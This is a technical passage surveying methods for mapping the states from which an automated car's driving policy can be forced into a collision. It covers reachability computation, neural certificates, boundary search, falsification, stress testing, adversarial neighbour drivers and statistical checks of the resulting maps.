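The same idea works when the physics is hidden as well. In *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024) run a simulator for one short step under several inputs and estimate the Hamiltonian from how far the state moves. If the inputs act linearly, they test only the extreme inputs, which for a single leader would mean two runs per grid point. Their version looks for inputs that avoid failure, so an assessor has to take the minimum where they take the maximum. Because of this change, testing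 only the extremes when inputs do not act linearly would make the region too small for a hostile leader, whereas it makes Chilakamarri's region too large, which is cautious. For an assessor who has recordings but no simulator, *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) builds safe sets from the recorded trajectories.

A second test by Lin and colleagues shows why random simulation is a poor substitute for the backward computation. In the test, a rover steers around obstacles in the dark while its estimate of its own position gets worse. They ran 10,000 simulations with random position errors from each grid state. The results settled after 1,000 runs, which would normally suggest that the sample was large enough, but the simulations still missed many unsafe states that the backward computation found. Random errors seldom occur in the most harmful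 order, which the backward computation searches for directly.

They also tested a neural network trained to imitate the rover's controller. Because a sensor error changes the network's input, they first computed limits on its output for every possible error, which took about 30 minutes, and then solved the equation in about 20 seconds. An assessor could use the same approach to combine an error in the measured gap with the leader's worst behaviour. The results are somewhat cautious because the output limits are wider than the range of actual outputs. In a separate comparison, NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates whole sets of states through the network and the equations of motion, produced regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large, and the excess grew with the time horizon.

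The grid introduces error because the solver interpolates between points. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes lower and upper bounds on V that account for this error, giving one region guaranteed to contain the true region and another guaranteed to lie inside it. A less demanding check is to halve the grid spacing and see how far the region's edge moves.

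### Neural solutions for more variables

When the policy responds to more than about five variables, a neural network can replace the grid. *DeepReach* (2020) introduced this approach. Training samples random states and times, computes the residual (how far the network's V is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Memory use then depends on the size of the network rather than the number of grid cells.

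The training treats errors in both directions alike, so the network may label an unsafe state safe about as readily as the reverse. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains the network to err toward labeling states unsafe. Its network can only subtract from g, so V can never exceed g. The training also pushes the residual below zero by a margin ε. The exact solution of the shifted equation lies below the true V, by at most ε × τ, so its region contains the whole true region. Another term in the training rewards the largest V that meets these conditions. Without this term, the network learned to label every state unsafe, which meets the conditions but is useless.

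The margin also covers errors in the model. If the surrogate's Hamiltonian differs from the true one by no more than ε, a solution that keeps the margin everywhere still contains the true region. To rely on this, the assessor must know how wrong the surrogate can be. The Koopman surrogate has no such allowance for error.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) addresses problems with still more variables. Its method simulates a step with each input at its upper and lower limit and compares the resulting values, which avoids computing slopes of V. It also splits the time horizon into windows and trains backwards from the last one, freezing the result for each window before moving to the preceding one.

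The table gives error rates for problems with a known solution. The first four rows cover a problem in which one aircraft tries to hit another, expressed first in relative coordinates (three variables) and then in absolute coordinates (six). The last two rows cover networks of linked components whose structure allows an exact solution.

| Method | Variables | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe |
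|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepReach*, retrained by Givens and colleagues | 3 | 0.22% | 0.59% |
| Givens and colleagues | 3 | 0.09% | 0.71% |
| *DeepReach*, retrained by Givens and colleagues | 6 | 1.23% | 0.32% |
| Givens and colleagues | 6 | 0.06% | 0.65% |
| Feng and colleagues | 40 | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Feng and colleagues | 80 | 2.1% | 0.005% |

The 0.09% is an average over five training runs. Four of them missed nothing, so the fifth missed about 0.45%. An assessor should therefore train several networks and compare their regions. On the 80-variable problem, an earlier neural method scored almost the same as Feng's, so the new method's advantage has to show up on harder problems.

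In one of those problems, which is closer to driving, two cars approach each other through a passage narrowed by a stranded vehicle, and one must give way early. The problem has ten variables and lasts eight seconds. From typical starting positions, Feng's method got both cars through in 99.7% of 100,000 runs, compared with 2.5% and 3.5% for two earlier methods. However, the cars cooperate, so the test does not show how well the method would find the worst behaviour of a hostile driver.

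These maps are not safe to rely on alone, even when their error rates are low, because the rates are averages over randomly chosen states and a hostile driver would look for the states where the map is wrong. In the six-variable problem, Givens and colleagues also used their solution to override a simple controller. Starting from states known to be safe, the aircraft collided in 7.8% of runs against the stronger of two simulated pursuers, compared with 16% without the override.

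### What a certificate guarantees

A neural solution becomes a proof only if someone shows that the network satisfies the required conditions at every state. Givens and colleagues prove that if the residual never exceeds some δ, raising the threshold from V ≤ 0 to V ≤ δτ gives a region that contains the true one. They estimate δ from 200,000 random samples, which shows with 99.9% confidence that the limit holds on 99% of the states and times. The remaining 1% could contain a violation of any size, so they do not call the result a formal certificate. Their 9- and 13-variable problems also have no exact solution to check against.

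*HJ-Gauss* (2026) solves the equation by random sampling and leaves the states in a band around the edge of the region undecided. With a chosen probability, it classifies every state outside the band correctly. More computation narrows the band only up to a point, because part of the error comes from simplifying the equation.

Formal verification covers every state without sampling. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) builds on *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) to certify a fixed policy. A solver proves that no state in the certified region breaks the safety rule and that the policy never leads out of the region at the next step, so a system that starts there stays safe indefinitely. During training, the method maps whole areas where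 these conditions fail, which gives the network more to learn from than isolated counterexamples.

| System | Variables | Truly safe states certified |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 95% |
| Small racing car | 4 | 62% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 45% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% |

A low percentage here means the method is too cautious, because the missing states are safe but not proven safe. Two other limitations matter more to an assessor. The proof applies to a neural model of the system, so it holds for the real system only if the two agree inside the region. Also, none of the five systems includes an opponent. For car-following, the second condition would have to hold for every acceleration the leader can choose.

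*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) instead computes forwards from a small box of starting states. It produces an enclosure guaranteed to contain every trajectory from that box, even when the controller and the system model are both neural networks. An assessor could apply this to boxes just outside a computed region. If the enclosure never reaches contact for any permitted leader behaviour, the whole box is safe in the model.

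The signs and labels differ between papers, so they need checking before the results are compared. In Clement's work, V ≤ 0 marks the safe states, the opposite of the convention used above. In Givens's paper, a "false positive" is a safe state classified as unsafe, whereas in Feng's it is an unsafe state classified as safe.

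## Searching for the region by running the policy

The backward computation needs either equations for the traffic or the policy's command at every point of a grid. An assessor may have neither, because the policy may be a program whose code can't be inspected, depend on the last few seconds of driving, or react to more cars than a grid can represent. The assessor can still run the policy in a simulator from chosen starting states and record which ones lead to a crash. Each run tests one starting state and one behaviour of the neighbouring vehicles, so the methods differ mainly in how they choose the next run.

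### The plain grid

The simplest method is to run the policy from every combination of a few values of each variable. Using 20 values each for the automated car's speed, the leader's speed and the gap requires 20³ = 8,000 runs. At one second per run, a single computer finishes in a little over two hours, or in about 22 hours if the assessor tries ten scripted leader behaviours from every state. Adding a second neighbour's speed and distance and the automated car's latest acceleration makes six variables, which raises the number of runs to 20⁶ = 64 million and the time to two years, even with only one leader behaviour per state.

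The result is a map that labels each point as a crash or not. The runs are independent, so many computers can share them, and the method requires no assumptions about the shape of the dangerous region. However, it can miss dangerous patches narrower than the spacing between points. For example, twenty evenly spaced gaps from 0 to 20 m are just over 1 m apart, so a patch half a metre wide can lie between two of them.

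With three variables, a grid search takes little enough computation to run first, and it provides a baseline for more sophisticated methods. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) starts with a full grid over the automated car's speed, an obstacle's speed and the initial distance between them.

### Searching for the edge

Most grid runs land well inside the safe or the dangerous area, where a neighbouring run has already made the result predictable. A boundary search spends its runs near the edge instead. It relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested state from the results nearby and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, used one to locate the limits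 of an automated car approaching a traffic jam. The version below follows *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026):

1. Run the policy from a few scattered states. Record 1 for a crash and 0 for no crash.
2. Fit the Gaussian process, which gives every untested state a prediction m and an uncertainty σ.
3. Score each untested state as |m − 0.5| − κσ, where κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Run the state with the lowest score, which is close to the predicted edge, poorly known, or both.
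4. With a small probability γ, run a random state instead.
5. Refit and repeat until the runs are used up or the edge stops moving.

In a small example on the plane of speed and gap, the policy always brakes at 3 m/s², and the leader, travelling at 2.0 m/s, brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. The cars touch if the gap is less than v²/6 − 1/3 metres, where v is the automated car's speed in m/s. This formula is used only to check the search's answer. The 25 candidate states combine speeds of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s with gaps of 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 7 m. Before any runs, the model predicts 0.5 everywhere with an uncertainty of 0.5. It uses a squared-exponential correlation with a length scale of half of each axis. The search sets κ to 1 and uses no random runs. When two states tie, it runs both before refitting the model.

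| Run | Speed and gap | Prediction | Uncertainty | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The four corners | – | – | – | Crash only at 6 m/s, 1 m |
| 5 | 4 m/s, 1 m | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 | Crash |
| 6 | 6 m/s, 4 m | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 | Crash |
| 7 | 3 m/s, 4 m | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.22 | No crash |
| 8 | 4 m/s, 5.5 m | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.22 | No crash |

If predictions above 0.5 count as crashes, the model classifies 23 of the 25 states correctly after eight runs. It wrongly predicts crashes at 4 m/s with a 2.5 m gap and at 5 m/s with a 4 m gap; in both cases the car stops 17 cm short. The next states to run would be 3 m/s with a 1 m gap and 6 m/s with a 5.5 m gap, both also within 17 cm of the true edge of the crash region.

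The example also shows how the method can fail. At 3 m/s with a 5.5 m gap, the prediction is about −0.2, with little uncertainty, because the runs around it were safe. If someone had trained the policy to accelerate in a small patch around that state, the search would test that patch very late. The random runs in step 4 are the main protection, but a weak one. If one run in ten is random, 1,000 runs include about 100 random ones, and there is a 37% chance that all of them miss a patch covering 1% of the plane.

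Recording the smallest gap in each run gives the model more information than a crash label because it distinguishes a near miss from an easy stop. But *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out that the usual methods assume the measured quantity changes continuously. The smallest gap can jump when a policy brakes in one state and accelerates in a neighboring one. The same paper describes a cautious way of reporting results that classifies a state only when its whole confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold and leaves the rest undecided.

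Boundary searches also work in batches, which suits an assessor with many computers. *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) divides each batch among three levels of neighbour behaviour, then chooses states within each level. Once the assessor has estimated the boundary, they can calculate the distance from any state to it. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) calculates such distances for camera performance in bad weather. In car-following, the same calculation would show how far normal driving is from the dangerous region, but the assessor would first have to decide how many metres of gap should count as much as 1 m/s of speed.

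### When the same state gives different results

Repeating a run in the example always gives the same result, but large simulators are less consistent. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one scenario in CARLA five times with the same random seed and got two different outcomes. The runs matched until a collision, when the physics engine diverged. In such a simulator, the edge of the region is where the probability of an outcome crosses one half, and the assessor has to estimate it from repeated runs.

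The failure-boundary profile varies one measured quantity and holds the rest of the scene constant. In one scenario, two parked cars leave a corridor that narrows from 3.64 m to nothing over 12 steps, with three runs per step. Two curves describe each driving agent. Commitment is the probability that it attempts the passage, and competence is the probability that it gets through without contact. A learned agent called TFv6 began to attempt the corridor at a width of 2.82 m (95% interval 2.59 to 3.06) and to pass without contact at 2.84 m, so it mostly attempted only widths it could get through. Another, SimLingo, attempted the corridor at every width, even when it was closed, but passed without contact only from 3.38 m.

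The standard driving score did not reflect this difference because it rewards progress along the route. On the blocked widths, SimLingo averaged 52.2, more than any other agent, while the agents that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

For car-following, an assessor could fix both cars' speeds, vary the gap, and record whether the policy brakes and whether the cars collide. At each gap, a crash without braking suggests that the policy made the wrong decision, while a crash despite braking suggests that it braked too late or too weakly.

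Each fitted curve crosses one half only once, so it describes some behaviour poorly. In left turns across oncoming traffic, several agents collided at easy gaps as well as hard ones. TFv6's competence boundary was 2.87 seconds, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds. An interval that wide is a reason to plot the raw results, since there may be more than one dangerous range. The search is also slow, taking about 220 hours on one graphics processor to run seven agents on seven scenario families with only three runs per step.

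### Falsification

Falsification is the search for a single run that breaks a formal rule. The assessor writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "the gap is always greater than zero". A standard calculation turns each run into a number called robustness, which is positive if the run keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. For this rule, robustness is the smallest gap in the run, so a car that stops 7 cm short scores 0.07. If the simulator stops at contact, the rule needs a small safety distance in place of zero, or the score never becomes negative. An optimiser picks a starting state and a neighbour's behaviour, runs the simulation, and uses the score to choose a next run that is likely to score lower.

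*Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) uses a more elaborate rule, testing driving software against the safe distances of RSS. Whatever the rule, the method returns a counterexample. This proves that the simulated policy can break the rule, but does not show how large the dangerous region is or how often traffic enters it.

*D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) used falsification to look for hostile human driving that makes automated cars crash. In CARLA, three cars followed a hostile driver in single file under adaptive cruise control, which is a hand-designed system rather than a learned policy. The driver's goal was to make two of the followers come too close to each other without any of them coming too close to the hostile car. The search could vary throttle and braking freely, with 100 runs for each combination of speed and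 following distance. The paper compared two optimisers. Bayesian optimisation fits a model to past scores and runs the most promising candidate, while the cross-entropy method samples many candidates and shifts its sampling towards those that came closest to failure.

| Starting condition | Crashes, Bayesian optimisation | Crashes, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From rest | 1,594 | 369 |
| At steady speed | 1,840 | 869 |

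Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues think 100 runs were too few for the cross-entropy method, so the comparison applies to small numbers of runs. Crashes were most common when the cars aimed to stay 7 to 9 m apart and least common at 11 m or more. The crash totals overstate the number of distinct weaknesses because Bayesian optimisation keeps returning to conditions that have already caused crashes. In the settings the team examined in detail, the crashes fell into two or three clusters.

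### Searching for likely failures

A counterexample may depend on conditions that hardly ever occur. Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that are also likely. It trains an agent by reinforcement learning to disturb the simulation at each time step, and the agent's score has three parts:

- At every step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
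- If the run ends without a collision, it pays a fixed penalty plus an amount proportional to the smallest distance between the vehicles.
- If the run ends in a collision, it pays no final penalty.

An agent trained to cause failures usually causes them in much the same way. Diffusion-based failure sampling aims for variety. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples over many small steps, learns to generate disturbances. The assessor runs the policy under these disturbances, keeps those that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on them, and repeats the process. The final model returns a distribution of failures.

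Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried both on the driving software of a commercial automated truck. A car cut in ahead of the truck on a motorway, and the search added errors to the position at which the truck perceived it. Along the road, the errors had a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance. After 1,000 training runs for each method, the results were:

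| | Random errors | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the errors | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

The 94.6% measures how well the agent learned to cause crashes, not how often the truck would crash on a road. A log-probability closer to zero means the errors are more likely, so the failures found by diffusion sampling were far more plausible than those found by adaptive stress testing, even though adaptive stress testing explicitly rewards plausibility. The balance between collision rate and plausibility depends on the weights in the score. During tuning, reducing the fixed penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered the collision rate from 96% to 72% but raised the average log-probability from −5,360 to −2,124. Reports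 of failures found with this method should therefore include the weights.

Warner and colleagues disturbed the truck's perception but did not change how the other vehicle drove. To search speeds and gaps, an assessor would instead let the agent choose the lead vehicle's acceleration and take the probability of each acceleration from recorded traffic. This suits a safety assessment, but a security assessment should drop the probability term and keep only the physical limits.

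Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, spent three weeks running about 800 million random simulations of a car crossing a junction. They collected some 5,000 collisions, roughly one in 160,000 runs, which gave them an unusually good standard for judging their samplers. They then trained a separate diffusion model for each of the four directions from which another car could approach. Between 0.5% and 21% of the generated sensor errors led to a collision, and the generated runs covered between 43% and 90% of the range of known failures. The car under test used the IDM, so these results are for a simple driver.

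### Training a hostile neighbour

The most direct way to search for hostile driving is to train the neighbouring car by reinforcement learning to make the fixed policy crash, as Zhang and colleagues did on a simulated motorway. The trained driver adapts to what the automated car does, and the assessor can read the speeds and gaps that preceded each crash from a log.

In Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the neighbour earns 1 point if only the car under test crashes and 0.5 if both cars do, and it loses 1 if it crashes alone. The reward doesn't depend on whether the car under test could have escaped, so the neighbour can score as well by swerving into that car's path at the last moment as by exposing a real weakness. The paper reports that the tested policy's reward fell but gives no crash counts,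 which makes it hard to judge how well the neighbour exposed weaknesses.

### Impossible neighbours and unavoidable crashes

Ruan and colleagues add the missing check to training by combining ScenePilot's risk estimate with its test for avoidable collisions. While there is enough room to escape, training pushes the neighbour towards higher risk. When a collision is about to become unavoidable, it pushes only towards restoring that room. In scenarios where a car runs a red light, the combination led to collisions in 93% of runs, compared with 75% for the physical limit alone and 37% for the risk estimate alone. It also covered more than twice as much of the band in which crashes are avoidable but the policy fails.

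The average collision rate across eight kinds of scenario was 89%, but the policies were crude. Their only inputs were the distance to the next route point, their own speed, their turning rate, and whether there was a vehicle ahead, so they could not measure the gap. Ruan and colleagues also generated 100 left-turn encounters against CARLA's built-in autopilot and replayed them on other driving systems. The autopilot crashed in 11% of the encounters, two learned planners more capable than the crude policies crashed in 15% and 16%, and one of the crude policies crashed in 88%.

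An assessor who reuses their braking test should correct one case. When the rear car brakes harder than the front car, the gap can be smallest while both are still moving, at the moment their speeds match. The published formula therefore takes the larger of two distances: the difference between the stopping distances, and (v_r − v_f)²/(2(b_r − b_f)), where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and b_r and b_f are their braking decelerations. But the second distance matters only if the speeds match before the front car stops. For a rear car at 4.0 m/s braking at 6.5 m/s² and a front car at 2.0 m/s braking at 6 m/s², the speeds would take 4 seconds to match, and both cars stop well before then. The formula gives a limit of 4.0 m instead of the correct 0.90 m, so a crash from a 2.4 m gap would wrongly count as unavoidable by braking.

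After the search, Warner and colleagues classified four of the nine collisions found by diffusion sampling as unavoidable because the required deceleration exceeded 7 m/s², the most the truck could manage. This test is too lenient because required deceleration rises without limit as a gap closes, so it would also exceed 7 m/s² just before impact if the truck failed to brake. In these runs, the required deceleration crossed the limit on average only 0.23 seconds before the collision. A fairer test would be whether full braking from the moment the other car entered the lane would have prevented the collision.

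A benchmark driver's crash does not prove that the collision was unavoidable either. In one of Bulat and colleagues' scenarios, a vending machine stood partly in the lane, and the measured free width was always enough to pass. The rule-based expert they used as a reference still hit the machine in all 36 runs.

The opposite mistake is to reject crashes that matter. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) labels a crash invalid if the neighbouring car cut in or braked when it was closer than a safe distance, or if it accelerated into the automated car from behind. For an automated car at 4.0 m/s and a leader at 2.0 m/s, the paper's formula requires 7.0 m. *Dynasto* calculates distance from the two vehicles' position coordinates. If those coordinates mark the centres of cars 5 m long, a 2.4 m gap is a distance of 7.4 m and passes. But if someone reads the 7.0 m as a bumper-to-bumper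 gap, the same state fails, and the search rejects every crash that starts with the leader braking there. Such rules suit tests of how a policy copes with reasonable drivers, but a security assessment should keep every avoidable crash that a physically possible manoeuvre can cause.

### Many copies of one failure

A search that rewards crashes tends to find one way to cause a crash and repeat it. In the 2025 study of Bayesian optimisation, one search settled in a single area and found one group of critical runs, while another that kept exploring found both groups. One of the two groups came from a failure of the simulation's solver, so a cluster's contents need checking before it is counted as a weakness of the policy. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer first tried one diffusion model for all four directions of approach, but the direction with the most failures dominated the training data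 and the model underrepresented the others.

The failure rate can rise even as the variety of failures found falls. The same team compressed each 1,000-step diffusion model into a single-step one, which cut the time to generate 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. For cars approaching from the north, the share of samples that caused a collision rose from 0.5% to 2.3%, while coverage of the known failures fell from 90% to 20%.

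Dynasto separates finding failures from counting them. Its search has two steps. A neighbour trained by reinforcement learning first discovers manoeuvres that cause valid crashes, and a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the best candidates, then replays those manoeuvres from other starting speeds, positions and lanes. With the same budget of 4,000 runs, this found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained neighbour alone. Two further steps reduce the list:

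1. Remove near-duplicates. Humeniuk and colleagues compare the relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps and treat two crashes as one if they differ by less than a threshold, which they tuned on about 100 hand-sorted scenarios.
2. Group the remaining crashes by what happened. Each crash becomes a sequence of events, such as a cut-in, then braking, then contact. The distance between two crashes is the number of events that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, and a clustering algorithm groups the closest ones.

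For each of the two learned policies tested, about 200 distinct failures fell into about 12 patterns, including failing to brake for a slowing leader, changing lanes into an adjacent car, and merging too close in front of another vehicle. Random starting conditions produced fewer failures than the genetic algorithm, but the difference in the number of patterns was not statistically significant. An assessor who mainly wants to know how many ways a policy can fail may therefore gain little from a sophisticated second step. The tests used a simple two-dimensional simulator with only two vehicles, so there may be more patterns in dense traffic.

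Warner and colleagues grouped 300 of the stress-testing failures by the sensor errors that caused them. Principal component analysis reduced each sequence of errors to a few dominant patterns, which a standard clustering method sorted into three groups. Feeding a typical error sequence from each group back into the simulator reproduced the crash in every scenario they tried, so an engineer can test a repair against three cases instead of 300. But the three groups are not a complete list. For errors along the road, the first three patterns account for only 40% of the variation, and all 300 failures came from an agent that was already repeating itself.

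### When a search finds nothing

The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors, yet both guided searches found some within 300 test runs. Having no collisions in 2,000 runs is still compatible with a collision rate of about one in 670.

A search can also find no successful attacks because of how success is defined. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues tested a simpler hostile manoeuvre at following distances of 2, 3 and 4 m. With Bayesian optimisation, none of the 300 runs met the two-part goal, but all 300 ended with the car behind hitting the hostile driver, a kind of crash the goal excluded. A chart of successful attacks would therefore show nothing at those distances, even though the controller failed every time.

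Before trusting a search that finds no failures, an assessor can run the same search on a deliberately faulty policy, such as one that accelerates in a small range of speeds and gaps. If the search misses the planted fault half the time, finding no failures in the real policy is weak evidence that it has no such fault. The report should also give the number of runs, the ranges of the starting states, the limits on the neighbour's acceleration and the definition of a failure, since the search could not have found a crash outside any of these limits.

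### When to search and when to compute backwards

Backward computation covers every permitted leader behaviour, but it can handle only a few variables unless a neural network replaces the grid. A search runs the real policy, including its memory and sensor processing, and each crash it finds comes with a run that anyone can replay. But a search can miss crashes, so the region it maps is usually too small.

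| Situation | Method | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| The policy responds only to two speeds and a gap, and the assessor can query it | Backward computation with the policy's real commands | The whole region, for every leader behaviour within the limits |
| Sealed policy, about three variables | Plain grid, then a boundary search | A map with an edge, for the leader behaviours tested |
| One variable of interest, results vary between runs | Failure-boundary profile | An edge with an interval |
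| A formal rule, and doubt about whether the policy can break it | Falsification | One counterexample |
| Many variables, ordinary disturbances | Adaptive stress testing | Repeated examples of one or a few failures |
| Many variables, and variety matters | Diffusion sampling | A distribution of failures |
| Many variables, hostile driving | Trained neighbour with a check for avoidable crashes | A hostile driver and its crashes |

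For car-following, the two approaches work well together, because searches with the full policy and several cars can test states just outside a region computed in three variables. If a search from one of these states finds a crash while the leader stays within the assumed limits, the computed region is too small, even if the solver was accurate. If a search finds no crash from a state inside the region, the computation may still be right, because the search may not have tried the leader behaviour that causes the collision.

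## Checking that the region found is the real one

A map of the security-critical region can wrongly mark a safe state as vulnerable, or it can omit a state from which a neighbouring driver could force a collision. The first error makes the car more cautious than necessary, perhaps by keeping a larger gap. The second is worse, because engineers who use the map to decide where to retrain or override the policy will leave it unchanged in the missed state, and one missed state is enough for a hostile driver to cause a collision.

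Li and colleagues started all their runs inside the region, and over 99% of them reached the target set. These runs could not reveal states that the region wrongly leaves out. To look for those states, the assessor has to start runs outside the region.

### What a clean test outside the region proves

Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 random states from outside the computed region, runs the policy from each against the worst leader behaviour they can find, and sees no collisions. If a share p of the states outside the region led to collisions, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the share is no higher than about 0.3%. In general, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, provided none ends in a collision. Lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 collision-free runs.

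The limit is looser than it sounds because it is a share of the states outside the computed region, which are usually most of the state space. If the computed region covers 2% of all states, 0.3% of the rest could be 13% of the true region. If it covers 0.1%, the missed states could be three quarters of the true region.

The limit also applies only to the distribution of states the assessor sampled from. If the states come from settled traffic on the 230 m ring, 1,000 runs without a collision provide almost no evidence about a 2.4 m gap. Sampling uniformly over all speeds and gaps would cover the 2.4 m gap, but the limit still wouldn't apply to a hostile driver, who doesn't choose states uniformly.

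### How a thin strip escapes

Small errors in a model mostly shift the edge of the region, so the missed states often form a thin strip just outside it. Suppose the leader is travelling at 2.0 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. The model assumes that the automated car brakes at 3 m/s², but the real car manages only 2.98 m/s². The true edge then lies at a gap 4 mm larger than the computed one when the automated car is travelling at 2 m/s, and 4 cm larger when it is travelling at 6 m/s.

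If the assessor samples speeds from 2 to 6 m/s and gaps up to 20 m, this strip makes up 0.11% of the states outside the computed region. There is a 33% chance that all 1,000 runs miss it. Contacts in this strip would be harmless, at less than 0.5 m/s. But the runs would be just as likely to miss the strip if the policy failed to brake there at all and the crashes were severe.

Sampling near the edge is much more likely to find the strip. If the assessor draws only 100 states, all from the half-metre of gap just outside the computed edge, the chance of missing it falls to 2%.

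### Importance sampling

An assessor who samples mostly near the edge can't use the sample's failure share as the overall failure share, because edge states are overrepresented. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result. If the assessor draws a state 20 times as often as the original distribution would, a failure there counts as one twentieth of a failure.

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (April 2026), Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues tried this on a cruise-control problem in which a car must brake to avoid hitting the car ahead. They began with the states that a simplified model classifies as safe if the car can brake at 8 m/s². To imitate model error, they then simulated a car that brakes at only 3 m/s² and counted a failure whenever the two cars touched within 10 seconds. Every failure is therefore a state that the simplified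 model had wrongly classified as safe. In 100 million random runs, the failure rate was 0.00845, or about one in 118. The failures lay in a small area near the boundary of the supposedly safe set.

The method has four steps:

1. Search for the boundary between failures and successes, using a Gaussian process as in the previous section, and draw a flat-sided shape around the failures.
2. Draw a share α of the test states from inside that shape and the rest from the original distribution.
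3. Run each state, weight the failures and average them.
4. Add a margin for chance, which depends on the number of runs and on how much the weighted results vary.

The draws from the original distribution can catch any failures outside the shape. They also keep every weight from exceeding 1/(1 − α), which the margin in step 4 requires.

In the cruise-control test, the amount by which the upper limit exceeded the true share shrank roughly in proportion to the number of runs. With plain random sampling, it shrank in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs reduced it only about threefold. The number of runs saved depends on what the assessor wants to know. The table applies the formula from Dietrich and colleagues to their failure share of 0.00845, assuming that half the draws come from the shape and that the shape is twice as large as the true failure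 area. It leaves out the runs needed to find the shape.

| Goal | Plain random runs | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the share with a standard error of 10% | 11,700 | 290 |
| 95% upper limit within 10% of the true share | 35,000 | 28,000 |
| 95% upper limit within 1% of the true share | 3.2 million | 550,000 |

A few hundred runs give a good estimate of how much the map missed. A guaranteed limit on that share takes many more runs, and importance sampling reduces the number only slightly unless the limit has to be tight, because part of the margin depends only on the number of runs. This example is also fairly easy, since 1,000 plain random runs would find about eight failures. Importance sampling's advantage in estimating the missed share grows as failures become rarer.

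The team's other test was a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, where the true failure share was about 0.0137. With a million runs, importance sampling gave an upper limit of 0.0138 on that share, and plain sampling gave 0.0143. The shape missed some of the failures, which were scattered across the other dimensions.

The method assumes that a run can establish whether a starting state leads to failure, which is true when the leader follows a known rule. With a hostile leader, the assessor must search for its worst behaviour from each starting state and may not find it. The resulting limit then covers only the collisions the search can find.

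### Four checks in simulation

The next checks change one thing at a time, so that a disagreement points to its cause. They start with the cheapest.

An assessor who computed the region from a surrogate model should run the real policy from states on both sides of the region's edge and compare the outcomes. It also helps to compare the accelerations the surrogate predicts with those the policy commands, because a surrogate with a small average error can still predict braking in the few states where the policy accelerates.

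Checking the region in a second simulator is useful because simulators differ in how quickly a car obeys a command. Jang and colleagues trained one version of their controller on the assumption that the car reaches the commanded acceleration instantly. For example, suppose an automated car at 4.0 m/s is 2.4 m behind a leader at 2.0 m/s, and the automated car brakes at 3 m/s² while the leader brakes at 6 m/s². If its brakes respond instantly, the automated car stops 7 cm behind the leader, but a delay of 0.02 seconds is enough to cause a collision.

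*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), a study of car-following, lists other vehicle properties that an assessor could vary: mass, air drag, engine output, engine inertia and tyre friction. Friction limits how hard a car can brake. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, typical of packed snow, the limit on a level road is about 2.9 m/s², so a policy that relies on braking at 3 m/s² no longer stops in time.

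The second simulator should also let the policy act at the same rate as in the car. During training, the policy of Lichtlé and colleagues chose a new acceleration only once a second, although the simulator updated the traffic every 0.1 seconds. If an assessor tests such a policy at ten decisions a second but the car will use one, the region found will be too small.

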